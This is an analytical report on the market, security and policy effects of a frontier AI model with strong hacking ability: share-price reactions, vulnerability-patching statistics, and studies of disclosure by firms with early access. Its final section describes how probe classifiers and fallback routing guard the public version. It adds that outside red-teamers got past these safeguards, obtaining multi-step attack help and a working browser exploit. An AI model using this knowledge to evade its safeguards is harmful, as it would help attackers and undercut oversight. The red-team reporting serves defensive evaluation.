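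Mythos was a plausible trigger for both spring sell-offs, but neither had a single clear cause. Barchart, a market-data site, noted that the whole market fell sharply on 27 March because of geopolitical uncertainty. On 9 April software stocks fell while the wider market rose, but this was two days after Anthropic announced the model, which is slow for such widely reported news. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) also mentioned worries about private credit and reported that the brokerage BTIG had downgraded Zscaler. Investors had already been selling software stocks for months, and the S&P 500 software index had lost almost a quarter of its value that year.

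Being one of Anthropic's eleven named partners didn't protect CrowdStrike's shares. They fell further on 9 April than those of its rival SentinelOne, which was not a named partner and lost 5.4%.

### Would AI replace security products or increase demand for them?

Investors who sold in March and April mostly believed that customers would pay less for software if an AI model could do the same work. Traders called the resulting slump the "SaaSpocalypse", after software-as-a-service (SaaS), programs that companies rent by subscription. According to Barchart, the slump had erased about $2 trillion from the value of software companies since late 2025. In security, the theory was that a model like Mythos might become so good at detecting threats that companies would need fewer conventional products.

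Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, told Reuters on 9 April that a model able to expose years-old flaws showed how weak existing software was and how quickly AI was advancing compared with older software companies.

The opposite theory is that better hacking tools make protection more valuable. The investment bank Stephens argued this on the day of the leak, telling clients that the market had misunderstood the news. It said the model's "cyber capabilities" referred to its possible use in attacks, not to replacing security products. Stephens expected AI to make attacks more frequent.

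Three days later Alex Zukin, an analyst at Wolfe Research, upgraded CrowdStrike and set a target price of $450, about 22% above its last close. Zukin expected a "machine-speed" cyberwar and doubted that anyone who heard war was coming would "spend less on guns and ammo". The shares rose 4.6% that day before falling slightly. Ananthu C U (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike jumps as analyst flags 20% upside amid AI fears* that Wolfe expected little harm to security spending over the following twelve months, and a possible gain if companies rushed to strengthen their defences.

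Zukin's argument has a gap, because he also thought that most existing security tools were built for attacks at human speed and might not keep up. If so, frightened customers might buy new tools instead of more of the ones they had. Zukin's answer was that they would consolidate their spending with a few large suppliers such as CrowdStrike. That seems likely for big companies, but it is a forecast about buying habits more than about AI.

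Both theories can be right, because they apply to different products. Mythos Preview is best at finding flaws in code and building attacks that exploit them. It therefore competes directly with companies that sell code scanners, but much less with CrowdStrike, whose main product looks for intruders on running machines. BTIG seems to have made this kind of distinction. It downgraded Zscaler in April over demand and possible competition, but raised its target price for CrowdStrike to $764 on 26 May.

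### Security shares rose sharply in May

By the end of May, investors clearly favored the demand theory. Palo Alto Networks' shares rose 57% that month and CrowdStrike's 64%, the best month on record for each, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026). On 29 May CrowdStrike traded at about $729, far above the $450 target Wolfe had set two months earlier.

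Most of the rise came before Anthropic gave a timetable. CrowdStrike's gains of 4.2% and 8.3% on 28 and 29 May compound to about 13%, so the shares had already risen roughly 45% in May by the evening of 27 May. Ranasinghe (2026), in *US Software Stocks Gain On Industry Comeback*, reported that a fund of cybersecurity shares reached an all-time high on 19 May.

Mythos could still have contributed to the rally through its April launch. When KeyBanc, another investment bank, upgraded CrowdStrike on 21 April, it named the model as the catalyst. SentiSense's *KeyBanc Upgrades CrowdStrike to Overweight on AI Opportunity* reported that 60% of the corporate security chiefs KeyBanc surveyed expected a positive effect on their budgets within a year. In late May, Morgan Stanley was optimistic for a different reason, saying that finance chiefs were not cutting security budgets while the conflict between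 the United States and Iran was making attacks more likely.

The companies' own executives made the strongest claims. On 3 June, CrowdStrike (2026) published its results for the quarter that ended on 30 April. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said that cybersecurity and frontier AI had "collided" during the quarter and that "this was the Mythos moment". CrowdStrike had added $256 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions), a first-quarter record and 32% more than it had added in the same quarter a year earlier. It also raised its full-year forecast.

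Mythos can't explain much of that increase. Anthropic launched the model on 7 April, so customers knew about it for less than four weeks of the quarter, or about five if they had followed the leak. Joseph Gallo, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told CNBC in *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* that selling security software to a large company typically takes nine to twelve months. Most of the customers who signed in April must have begun talking to CrowdStrike long before they heard of Mythos, though worry about the model might have hurried some of them into signing. The raised forecast is better evidence for Kurtz's view, but it is still a prediction.

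Kurtz used the phrase to describe both fear of attackers and the new targets that companies create by installing AI systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he told analysts that companies need security products to protect those systems. That demand depends on how quickly companies adopt AI of any kind, and would exist even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said more than 1,200 companies had approached the firm to discuss AI, and that it had held 800 meetings in six weeks, close to 100 of which he had conducted himself. But he warned analysts not to expect a "windfall" in the next quarter, because customers still had to go through their normal buying process.

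CrowdStrike's shares fell 8% and Palo Alto Networks' 3% that week. Both companies had forecast faster growth, but investors had hoped for more. Gallo thought that people had expected the benefit too soon and that most of it would appear in 2027.

Later evidence partly supports the demand theory. In August, SiliconANGLE quoted a survey of CrowdStrike's customers in which a deputy security chief at a large financial firm said the firm had not cared much about AI security until "Mythos and AI capabilities" changed its strategy. SiliconANGLE believed demand had reached a turning point after Mythos, but it credited much of CrowdStrike's growth to other products and to customers won from competitors.

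### Other news in the week of the plan

Zscaler's shares had their worst day ever on 27 May, the day before Anthropic announced its plan. The company had beaten expectations for the quarter just ended, but its forecast for the current one disappointed investors. CNBC's *Zscaler tanks 31% for worst day ever on ‘prudent’ guidance, sales shakeup* attributed the fall to that forecast and to upheaval in the company's sales leadership. Because the fall and the announcement came in the same week, someone looking only at a weekly chart could mistake the fall for a reaction to Mythos.

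CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell about 3% the same day. Schaeffer's Research's *Zscaler Stock Rattles Cybersecurity Sector on Guidance Whiff* (2026) attributed the declines to Zscaler. Google had also just launched AI Threat Defense, a product meant to find and fix security threats with little human help. An automated news summary, ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Following Google AI Threat Defense Launch* (2026), cited investors' worries about Google as a second cause. The launch fits the replacement theory, which predicts that AI companies will sell their own security products, but it had no connection with Anthropic's plan.

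Most of the news on 28 May was good. Snowflake's shares rose 36%, their best day ever, because results published the evening before suggested that AI was bringing the software company more business. CNBC's *Snowflake surges 36% for best day ever on AI frenzy* and Carvalho's *US Stocks Set New Records* (2026) credited Snowflake with lifting other software shares, and Carvalho also mentioned hopes of a deal to extend the ceasefire between the United States and Iran. Barchart's *S&P 500 and Nasdaq 100 Post Record Highs on US-Iran Truce Reports* covered the ceasefire, new economic figures and more than a dozen individual companies, but did not mention Anthropic.

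Investors also distinguished between companies based on their results. Axios' *SaaS-pocalypse, not now* (2026) noted that traders were unimpressed by Salesforce, even though it beat expectations on the same evening as Snowflake. Salesforce shares closed slightly lower after a weak forecast.

CrowdStrike rose 4.2% on 28 May, just recovering its 3.4% loss from the day before, and Palo Alto Networks also ended the two days roughly where it had started. The second day's rise could have been a response to the Mythos plan or to Snowflake, or a rebound from the Zscaler scare.

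The 8.3% jump in both shares on 29 May is larger. Dell had reported the previous evening that its AI server revenue had risen more than eightfold, and CNBC's *Software stocks are crashing up. Here are the winners* (2026) reported that the main fund of US software shares rose 5%. That fund finished May up 21%, its best month since October 2001, according to Barchart (2026). Trading Economics' *US Stocks Post Strong Monthly Gains* (2026) attributed the rise in companies such as Microsoft and Oracle partly to Anthropic's new funding, not to its plan for Mythos.

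The share prices show no clear reaction to the 28 May plan. Other news may have hidden any effect. The plan could also have pushed prices in both directions, since a wider release might bring security companies more customers and a stronger competitor.

The replacement theory persisted, however. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, some software shares fell about 3%. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Release Renewed Pressure on Enterprise Software Stocks, Valuations* described this as a smaller repeat of earlier sell-offs. Investors worried about Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, and Oracle, which sells databases and business applications. That makes sense, because Fable 5 was available for ordinary office work and programming, although it refused much security work. ERP Today does not compare the falls with the wider market that afternoon, so it's hard to say how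 much Fable 5 contributed to them.

### What an event study would need

Economists usually tackle this problem with an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news and compares that with what happened. In the simplest version, the researcher takes several months of earlier prices and measures how closely the share follows an index. The abnormal return is the part of the day's move that the index does not explain:

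abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × index return)

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the index moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift. Suppose, for illustration, that CrowdStrike has a β of 1.2 against the software fund and no drift. When the fund rises 5%, as it did on 29 May, CrowdStrike should rise 6%. It rose 8.3% that day, leaving an abnormal return of 2.3%. That is unremarkable for a share that had moved more than 5% on 15 days in the previous year.

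Measuring the plan's effect on the market would require minute-by-minute prices. Snowflake's results were out before trading opened on 28 May, while Kachwala's report has a midday time stamp, so a sudden move just after Anthropic's post would be more informative than the whole day's change. Even that move could not be attributed to the plan alone, because Anthropic announced Opus 4.8 in the same post.

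The study would also have to allow for what investors already expected. Anthropic had said on 22 May that a general release would come "in the near future", and share prices should respond only to the part of the news that was new. It would need to set out in advance which companies Mythos threatens and which it might help. The average change in share price across all security companies could be zero even if makers of code scanners fell and CrowdStrike rose.

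One announcement can't support a firm conclusion, so the best study would combine several events, including the leak, the launch and the release. The June suspension would be particularly useful because it took the models away. If wider access was good for CrowdStrike, the suspension should have been bad for it, other things being equal.

### The Myriad prediction market

The clearest response came on Myriad, an online prediction market, where the implied chance of a Mythos release by the end of June rose from 17.5% to 44% on 28 May. People on Myriad trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 44 cents implies roughly a 44% chance of the event.

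The contract's price is easier to interpret than a share price, because the contract depended on the release and had nothing to do with Snowflake's sales or oil prices. The odds rose almost fourfold, from about 0.21 to 0.79. Traders evidently learned something from the announcement that they had not learned from Anthropic's statement six days earlier.

Traders still put the chance of a release by the end of June at 44%, although "in the coming weeks" most naturally suggests that month. They had some reason for doubt, since Anthropic had made the release conditional on safeguards it had not finished. Some may also have wondered whether a new Mythos-class model would count as "Mythos" under the contract's rules, regardless of when it was released.

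Anthropic released Fable 5 twelve days later, but 44% may still have been a good estimate, because events with a 44% chance happen often. The price reflected how likely traders thought a release was, not whether they wanted it or thought it would be safe. A trader who expected a wave of attacks and one who wanted a better coding tool would both have bought the contract if they expected the release soon. In a market with few traders, a handful of people can also move the price a long way.

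### Anthropic's valuation and planned listing

On the day it announced the plan, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. This valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the existing business at $900 billion. The round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon, so the other $50 billion came from new commitments.

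Quartz (2026) put the company's previous valuation, in February, at $380 billion. The new one was about two and a half times as high, which made Anthropic more valuable than OpenAI. Investors expected a great deal of growth, since the new valuation was about 20 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $47 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

The investors agreed on the price before Anthropic publicly announced the plan, so they can't have been reacting to the announcement. They may have known about the plan privately, but Anthropic's funding post does not mention Mythos and attributes the company's growth to businesses using Claude in their main operations. Investors who accepted that explanation could have paid the same price even if Anthropic had no model with unusual hacking ability.

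On 1 June Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A company must file this document before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic had not yet set a price or the number of shares, and said the offering would depend on market conditions. Because the draft was confidential, outsiders could not read how the company described the risks of releasing Mythos-class models.

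The listing gave Anthropic a reason to release a Mythos-class model soon, since new customers and higher revenue would help it sell shares. Critics also saw a commercial benefit in the company's warnings, which they said had helped it sell the model. But the listing was also a reason for caution, because a serious attack carried out with Fable 5 could have ruined the offering. Eleven days after the filing, the US government suspended both models, which gave prospective shareholders another risk to consider.

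## Whether defenders had enough of a head start

Defenders had enough of a head start if they finished their work before attackers could get a comparable model. Whether they did depends on which part of the work counts: finding flaws, reporting them to maintainers, writing patches or installing them.

Nine weeks was plenty of time to find flaws. By late May, people using Mythos Preview had found more serious flaws than they could check. Reporting and patching were much further behind, at least for open-source software. Patches protect people only once they are installed, and there are no good public figures on installation.

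### Anthropic's open-source figures of 22 May

The most detailed figures for the restricted period come from Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. In its progress report, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical, the top two severity grades. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14%.

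That 14% measures how quickly maintainers dealt with the reports they had received. It is a poor measure of the remaining danger, because an attacker with a comparable model could also find the flaws Anthropic hadn't reported. Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 candidates contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming the unchecked candidates were valid at the same rate as the checked ones. The 75 patches fixed about 2% of those flaws.

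The estimate of 3,900 may be too high. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the checked flaws were probably not a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most promising candidates for review first, the rest contain more false alarms. Mythos Preview also tended to overrate severity. Echo looked at 27 published flaws, eight of which the model had rated critical, and only one of those ratings held up. In one case the maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it.

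Anthropic also published a count for all severities, including minor flaws:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | – |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves Anthropic's wording for the last two figures on the right. Critics often quoted the 6% patch rate that comes from these figures. The rate is lower than 14% partly because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without checking them, sometimes at a maintainer's request. Some of those reports presumably describe flaws that aren't real, which nobody will patch.

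The same progress report gives a separate count of "more than ten thousand" serious flaws that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* combined the two sets, reporting more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source projects and only 97 patches. Those patches were for flaws from Anthropic's own open-source search, so the article wrongly suggests that the partners had fixed less than 1% of the serious flaws they found.

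### Why maintainers had patched so few

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches, which we can test against later figures. One was that on 22 May, software makers were still early in the 90 days they usually get to patch a flaw, so Anthropic expected many more patches soon. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, or about 12%, twice the share in May.

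Time helped, but less than Anthropic had suggested. All 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, about 60% of the group would still have had no known patch in November.

Anthropic also thought it was missing some fixes that maintainers had not announced. This is plausible, and would mean the 60% is too high by an unknown amount.

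The remaining reason was that maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The later figures support this explanation best. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent about 3,500 more reports, while maintainers released about 530 patches that it knew of. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,500 to almost 4,500, although some of those reports were mistaken or duplicates.

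Maintainers were one bottleneck, and Anthropic's reporting was another. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 confirmed serious flaws, but it had not yet reported another 827 to anyone, so maintainers could not have started patching those.

In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog of candidates at the pace of the first 60 days. Later figures make this estimate look optimistic, because by November the company's models had found about 15,000 more candidates, over four for every flaw Anthropic reported in that time.

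From May to November, maintainers released a little over three known patches a day. At that rate, waiting two more months would have brought roughly 200 more, of all severities. Those patches would have helped anyone using the affected software, but thousands of flaws would have remained. Nine weeks was not enough for open-source software as a whole, and no delay that people were seriously proposing would have been enough either.

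### Nine weeks compared with the usual deadlines

Anthropic announced the plan 51 days after launching Project Glasswing and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the launch. A flaw reported on launch day would still have been within the usual 90 days on both dates, and Anthropic reported most flaws later than that. When Garrity checked Anthropic's public list of findings on 9 June, only ten unpublished findings had passed the 90-day mark. Another 168 were due to reach it in the next 30 days.

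Users also need time to install a patch. To give them the usual 45 days before 9 June, maintainers had to release it by 25 April. Maintainers who patched a serious flaw took two weeks on average, so Anthropic would have had to report the flaw by 11 April, four days after the launch. Very few of the open-source flaws can have been reported and patched that early.

The head start also varied widely between organisations. Anthropic said at the launch that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. A firm that got it at the start of March would have had 100 days before the release of Fable 5.

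The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had at most a week's head start, or less if they were slow to pass its security checks. They brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic wrote that most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure to many others, so their late start also affects organisations beyond the 150.

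Other companies had no head start. On 21 August, more than ten weeks after Fable 5 came out, The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive its findings, but could not use the model directly. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work.

All of this assumes the head start ended on 9 June. If Fable 5's safeguards kept it from being much use to attackers, the head start lasted until someone released a comparable model without such safeguards. The best candidate is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai was due to publish around 28 August. By then, the first partners would have had more than 20 weeks and the June group about 12. Any maker that had received a report by 30 May would have had its full 90 days.

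### Large firms with early access disclosed many more flaws

The best evidence that the head start worked comes from large companies. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined on 19 May. He compared these 13 companies with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, because Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control from using any of its models. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

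Mosk mostly used the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register that gives each disclosed flaw a number. His method is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much the Glasswing firms' disclosures changed after they got the model and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. In simplified form, his equation is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

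N is the number of flaws in a firm's products made public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than a maker of routers, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change at firms with access.

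Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means the Glasswing firms disclosed about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they would have without access. The average Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 a month before the launch, so the increase was about 36 a month. The standard error implies a range of about 1.5 to 3.3 times. When he moved the launch date a year earlier in the analysis, he found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups' disclosure rates were already diverging.

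The number of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose about two and a half times. Before it had access, the average firm published about 4 internally discovered flaws a month, and afterwards it published 32.

The monthly estimates matter more to the question of the head start than the six-month average. Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures were up about 27% in the first month of access, 68% in the second, and between about 60% and 190% in later months. Much of the doubling therefore came after Anthropic had released Fable 5. The delay is consistent with firms having to fix flaws before publishing them, but it means the study's main result does not measure what firms achieved in nine weeks.

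Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, which are more like them. This comparison had to end in May because some of those firms may have gained access on 2 June. It showed an increase of about 40%, with weaker evidence. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference from the doubling, because the effect was still small in April and May.

### Those firms did not get slower at fixing flaws

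A firm that suddenly finds twice as many flaws might take longer to fix each one. To test this, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws found by outside researchers to the software's makers. It records the date of each report and publishes an advisory once the maker has released a fix. Glasswing firms were no slower than other makers after the launch, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also found that Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still shipped half of their fixes within a day.

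The Glasswing firms did not get slower at fixing these reported flaws, but they were already slow. Before the launch, they had fixed only 28% of them within 90 days. A nine-week head start is short when even some of the world's richest organisations often need more than three months to fix a flaw.

Both tests also leave out flaws that still have no fix, which could hide a large backlog. Glasswing's partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, while Mosk's 13 firms together published only about 470 extra flaws a month. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the backlog, because they cover different groups of organisations, but Mosk accepts that the firms may have been short of people to fix the flaws they had not yet disclosed.

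### The number of exploited flaws did not change

To see whether the extra disclosures led to more attacks, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share then fell by about two thirds because the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws. The number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch, that was 1.7% of roughly 380 flaws. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to about 630, the same 6.5 make up only 1%.

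Defenders found many flaws that attackers were not using. Fixing them may prevent future attacks, but there is no sign yet that it has stopped any. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive" because he has only 13 treated firms and exploitation is rare. He can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. He also expects any benefit to take time to appear, since most of the exploits that attackers used between April and September probably predate the launch.

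The study can't show what would happen once attackers had a Mythos-class model, which is what worried people in May. Mosk's comparison of how many flaws were exploited covers those published up to May and follows them for three months, ending at about the time Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights. The result is reassuring only about the danger of publishing so many flaws while attackers still had weaker tools.

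### Outside researchers moved to other software

Independent researchers look for flaws in large companies' products because many companies pay for valid reports. Mosk followed 7,237 of them from January 2025 to September 2026, comparing those who had worked on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 with those who had worked on Chinese products. After the launch, someone who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected, and about two and a half times as many in code from other companies outside China.

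These researchers were as likely to stay active as before. They had lost part of their market to the firms' own AI-assisted searches and moved to where there was less competition. That would help organisations outside Project Glasswing, which had no access to the model but got some extra attention from human researchers.

The shift helped the excluded firms, but too little to make up for two months without the model. Most independent researchers report few flaws, so even for those who specialised in Glasswing code, a 57% fall means each reported one fewer flaw every two years. Some of the fall may also be part of a decline that began in 2025.

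### Disclosures peaked after the release

Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 large organisations shows how much repair work remained on 9 June. Before the launch, the organisations had never published more than about 490 such flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Software makers usually publish a CVE record when they release a fix, so most of the flaws published in July were probably still open to attack when Fable 5 came out, whether or not anyone had found them.

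Mythos Preview doesn't account for all of the increase. Epoch AI's *Data on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI began a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May. The publicity also led more people to look for flaws. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, Poleg separately counted vulnerabilities from twenty vendors and found that the rise began in February, before the launch partners got early access in March.

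Still, Epoch AI's figures show disclosures rising in July, when they should have been falling if defenders had cleared most of the serious flaws by early June. This counts against the view that nine weeks was enough, though the figures don't show how many of the July flaws an attacker could have found with Fable 5.

### Garrity's count of Anthropic's fixes

Garrity (2026) gave the least favorable figures on Project Glasswing in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He wrote in September that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings but had listed only 2,736 of them in its public ledger, and that 202, or 0.8% of the total, had a fix.

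The 0.8% figure is calculated correctly, but it is a poor measure of how maintainers performed because they could not have fixed flaws that nobody had told them about. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The 202 fixes make up about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that the ledger showed as reported or fixed.

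Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher number at the time, 421 patches. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to maintain the ledger without reviewing it properly. The difference may also arise because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches and hides the details of each finding until its disclosure period ends. Outsiders can't confirm more than half of the patches Anthropic counted.

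His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own software, but they have more information than Claude about how people use it. Fewer flaws in the backlog were therefore urgent than Claude's ratings implied.

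Garrity also warned that someone else would find flaws that were left waiting. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger by November, meaning flaws that others had also found, up from two in September. The ledger's irregular updates probably explain part of that jump. If defenders made the other discoveries, the software is safer and Anthropic only wasted some effort. But the duplicates also show that other people, who could include attackers, were able to find many of the same flaws.

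So far there are few signs of that. VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic by early November and knew of attacks on only two. Like Mosk's result, this count covers only public flaws, so it can't show what attackers are doing with flaws they have kept to themselves.

### Why large firms gained while open-source repair lagged

Mosk's firms seem to have coped well with the new flaws, while open-source maintainers fell further behind. Much of the difference comes from who does the work. At a company such as Cisco, paid engineers can run the model on the company's code, dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes and fix the real flaws, and the company decides when to release the patch.

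Flaws in open-source software went through more steps before they were fixed. Anthropic had outside firms check some of its findings before it told the maintainers, which took time. By November it had sent most of its reports, 3,225 of 5,087, straight to maintainers, which skipped that step but left maintainers with more of the checking. Either way, a volunteer often had to write the patch, and paying for more computing power does not give volunteers more time to do so.

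Anthropic's opt-in scanning service for open-source projects, launched in October, also moved much of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. The other nine were awaiting assessment. The volunteers who checked these reports gained little from the service, but curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may get more useful reports.

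Part of the contrast comes from differences in reporting. Anthropic published figures for every stage of its open-source work, including thousands of unresolved candidates, while the large firms published only the flaws they were ready to disclose. Anthropic's open-source programme would have looked like a success if it had announced only the 629 patches, and Microsoft or Google might also appear to have a huge backlog if they published everything the model had suggested.

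The maintainers said they were overwhelmed, so the counting can't explain everything. Mosk's estimate also rises when he leaves out the Linux Foundation, which means disclosures grew less there than at the other Glasswing members on average. The Linux Foundation is only one organisation, but its software depends more on open-source developers than any other member's.

### Whether users installed the patches

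None of these counts measures how many machines were protected. Anthropic warns that a patch on its dashboard may not have reached many users, and Mosk can see when a maker released a fix but not whether anyone installed it. A hospital that postponed an update in May and still hadn't installed it by 9 June remained exposed to the flaws it fixed.

The number of updates was also growing quickly. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 new CVEs in 2026, more than 46% above its original forecast, as APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported on 1 July. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by early November, so even the higher forecast was too low. Most organisations use only a small part of the affected software, but they still have to work out which patches apply to them.

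Some evidence suggests that organisations were struggling to keep up. In a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, reported by Help Net Security, 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing the software they depend on was detecting more flaws than they could fix. Echo, which ran the survey, sells products for this problem. Eclypsium, another security company, wrote that patching was slowing down, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

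The closest thing to a direct test is how often attackers exploited a flaw after the software's maker had published it, since that is when slow patching matters. Mosk found only five such cases within 90 days among the Glasswing firms' flaws from the launch period. Users who were slow to install those patches mostly came to no harm, but few attackers can have had a model as good as Mythos Preview at the time.

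## Whether safeguards could replace restricted access

Defenders had only nine weeks before Fable 5's release, and most of the open-source repairs were unfinished. This mattered a great deal if attackers could easily get around the model's safeguards, but less if the safeguards worked.

Real safeguards are only partly effective. One that takes an expert a week to defeat will stop a casual criminal but perhaps not a ransomware group. So we need to know how much work an attacker must do to defeat a safeguard, and how much more useful the model's help would then be than what other models already give.

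### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so both have the hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them, describes a test of models' ability to exploit known flaws in Firefox. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 built a complete working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

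Classifiers on the public version, Fable 5, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some tasks involved in building leading AI models, and attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). Opus 4.8 normally answers the requests they flag. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, which customers had been able to use since 28 May, but this is true only while the classifiers work.

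Safeguards only partly replaced restricted access. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It used safeguards to sell the model for ordinary work while still restricting access to its hacking ability, much as Barak had proposed in April. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios there was no clear timeline for offering Mythos 5 to more vetted users.

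### How the system handles a request

Suppose a company asks Fable 5 to rewrite its accounting program in a newer programming language. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, checks the request for signs of hacking. It finds none, and Fable 5 does the work.

Penn gave Reuters the example of a college student who makes a risky request for help finding vulnerabilities in software. The probe should flag the conversation and send it to a second AI model trained to judge such cases. The system uses both results to decide whether to block Fable 5. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers and the student sees a notice about the switch. A developer who has connected their own software to Fable 5 gets a refusal by default, but can arrange for another model to answer.

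The student may still get useful help from Opus 4.8, because it can find many flaws and its safeguards are weaker. Anthropic accepted this because customers could already buy that level of help.

An attacker might also split a job into steps that look innocent, so Anthropic trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, the Chrome test, with Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic wrote that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in its hacking evaluations. No one tried to evade the classifiers in those evaluations.

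Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models, including business customers' data, for 30 days. This lets it look for attacks spread over many requests, which a check on a single conversation would miss.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A typical customer can use this figure to estimate how often to expect an interruption. It includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it doesn't measure how many attacks get through.

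The overall interruption rate is also of very little use to security workers. If 2% of all sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be 2%. Biologists were in a similar position, since Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to go to Opus 4.8.

### What outside testing could show

Before the release, several groups tried to jailbreak the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks because an attacker could reuse one method to get most or all kinds of hacking help, while a task-specific jailbreak works for only one job.

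| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
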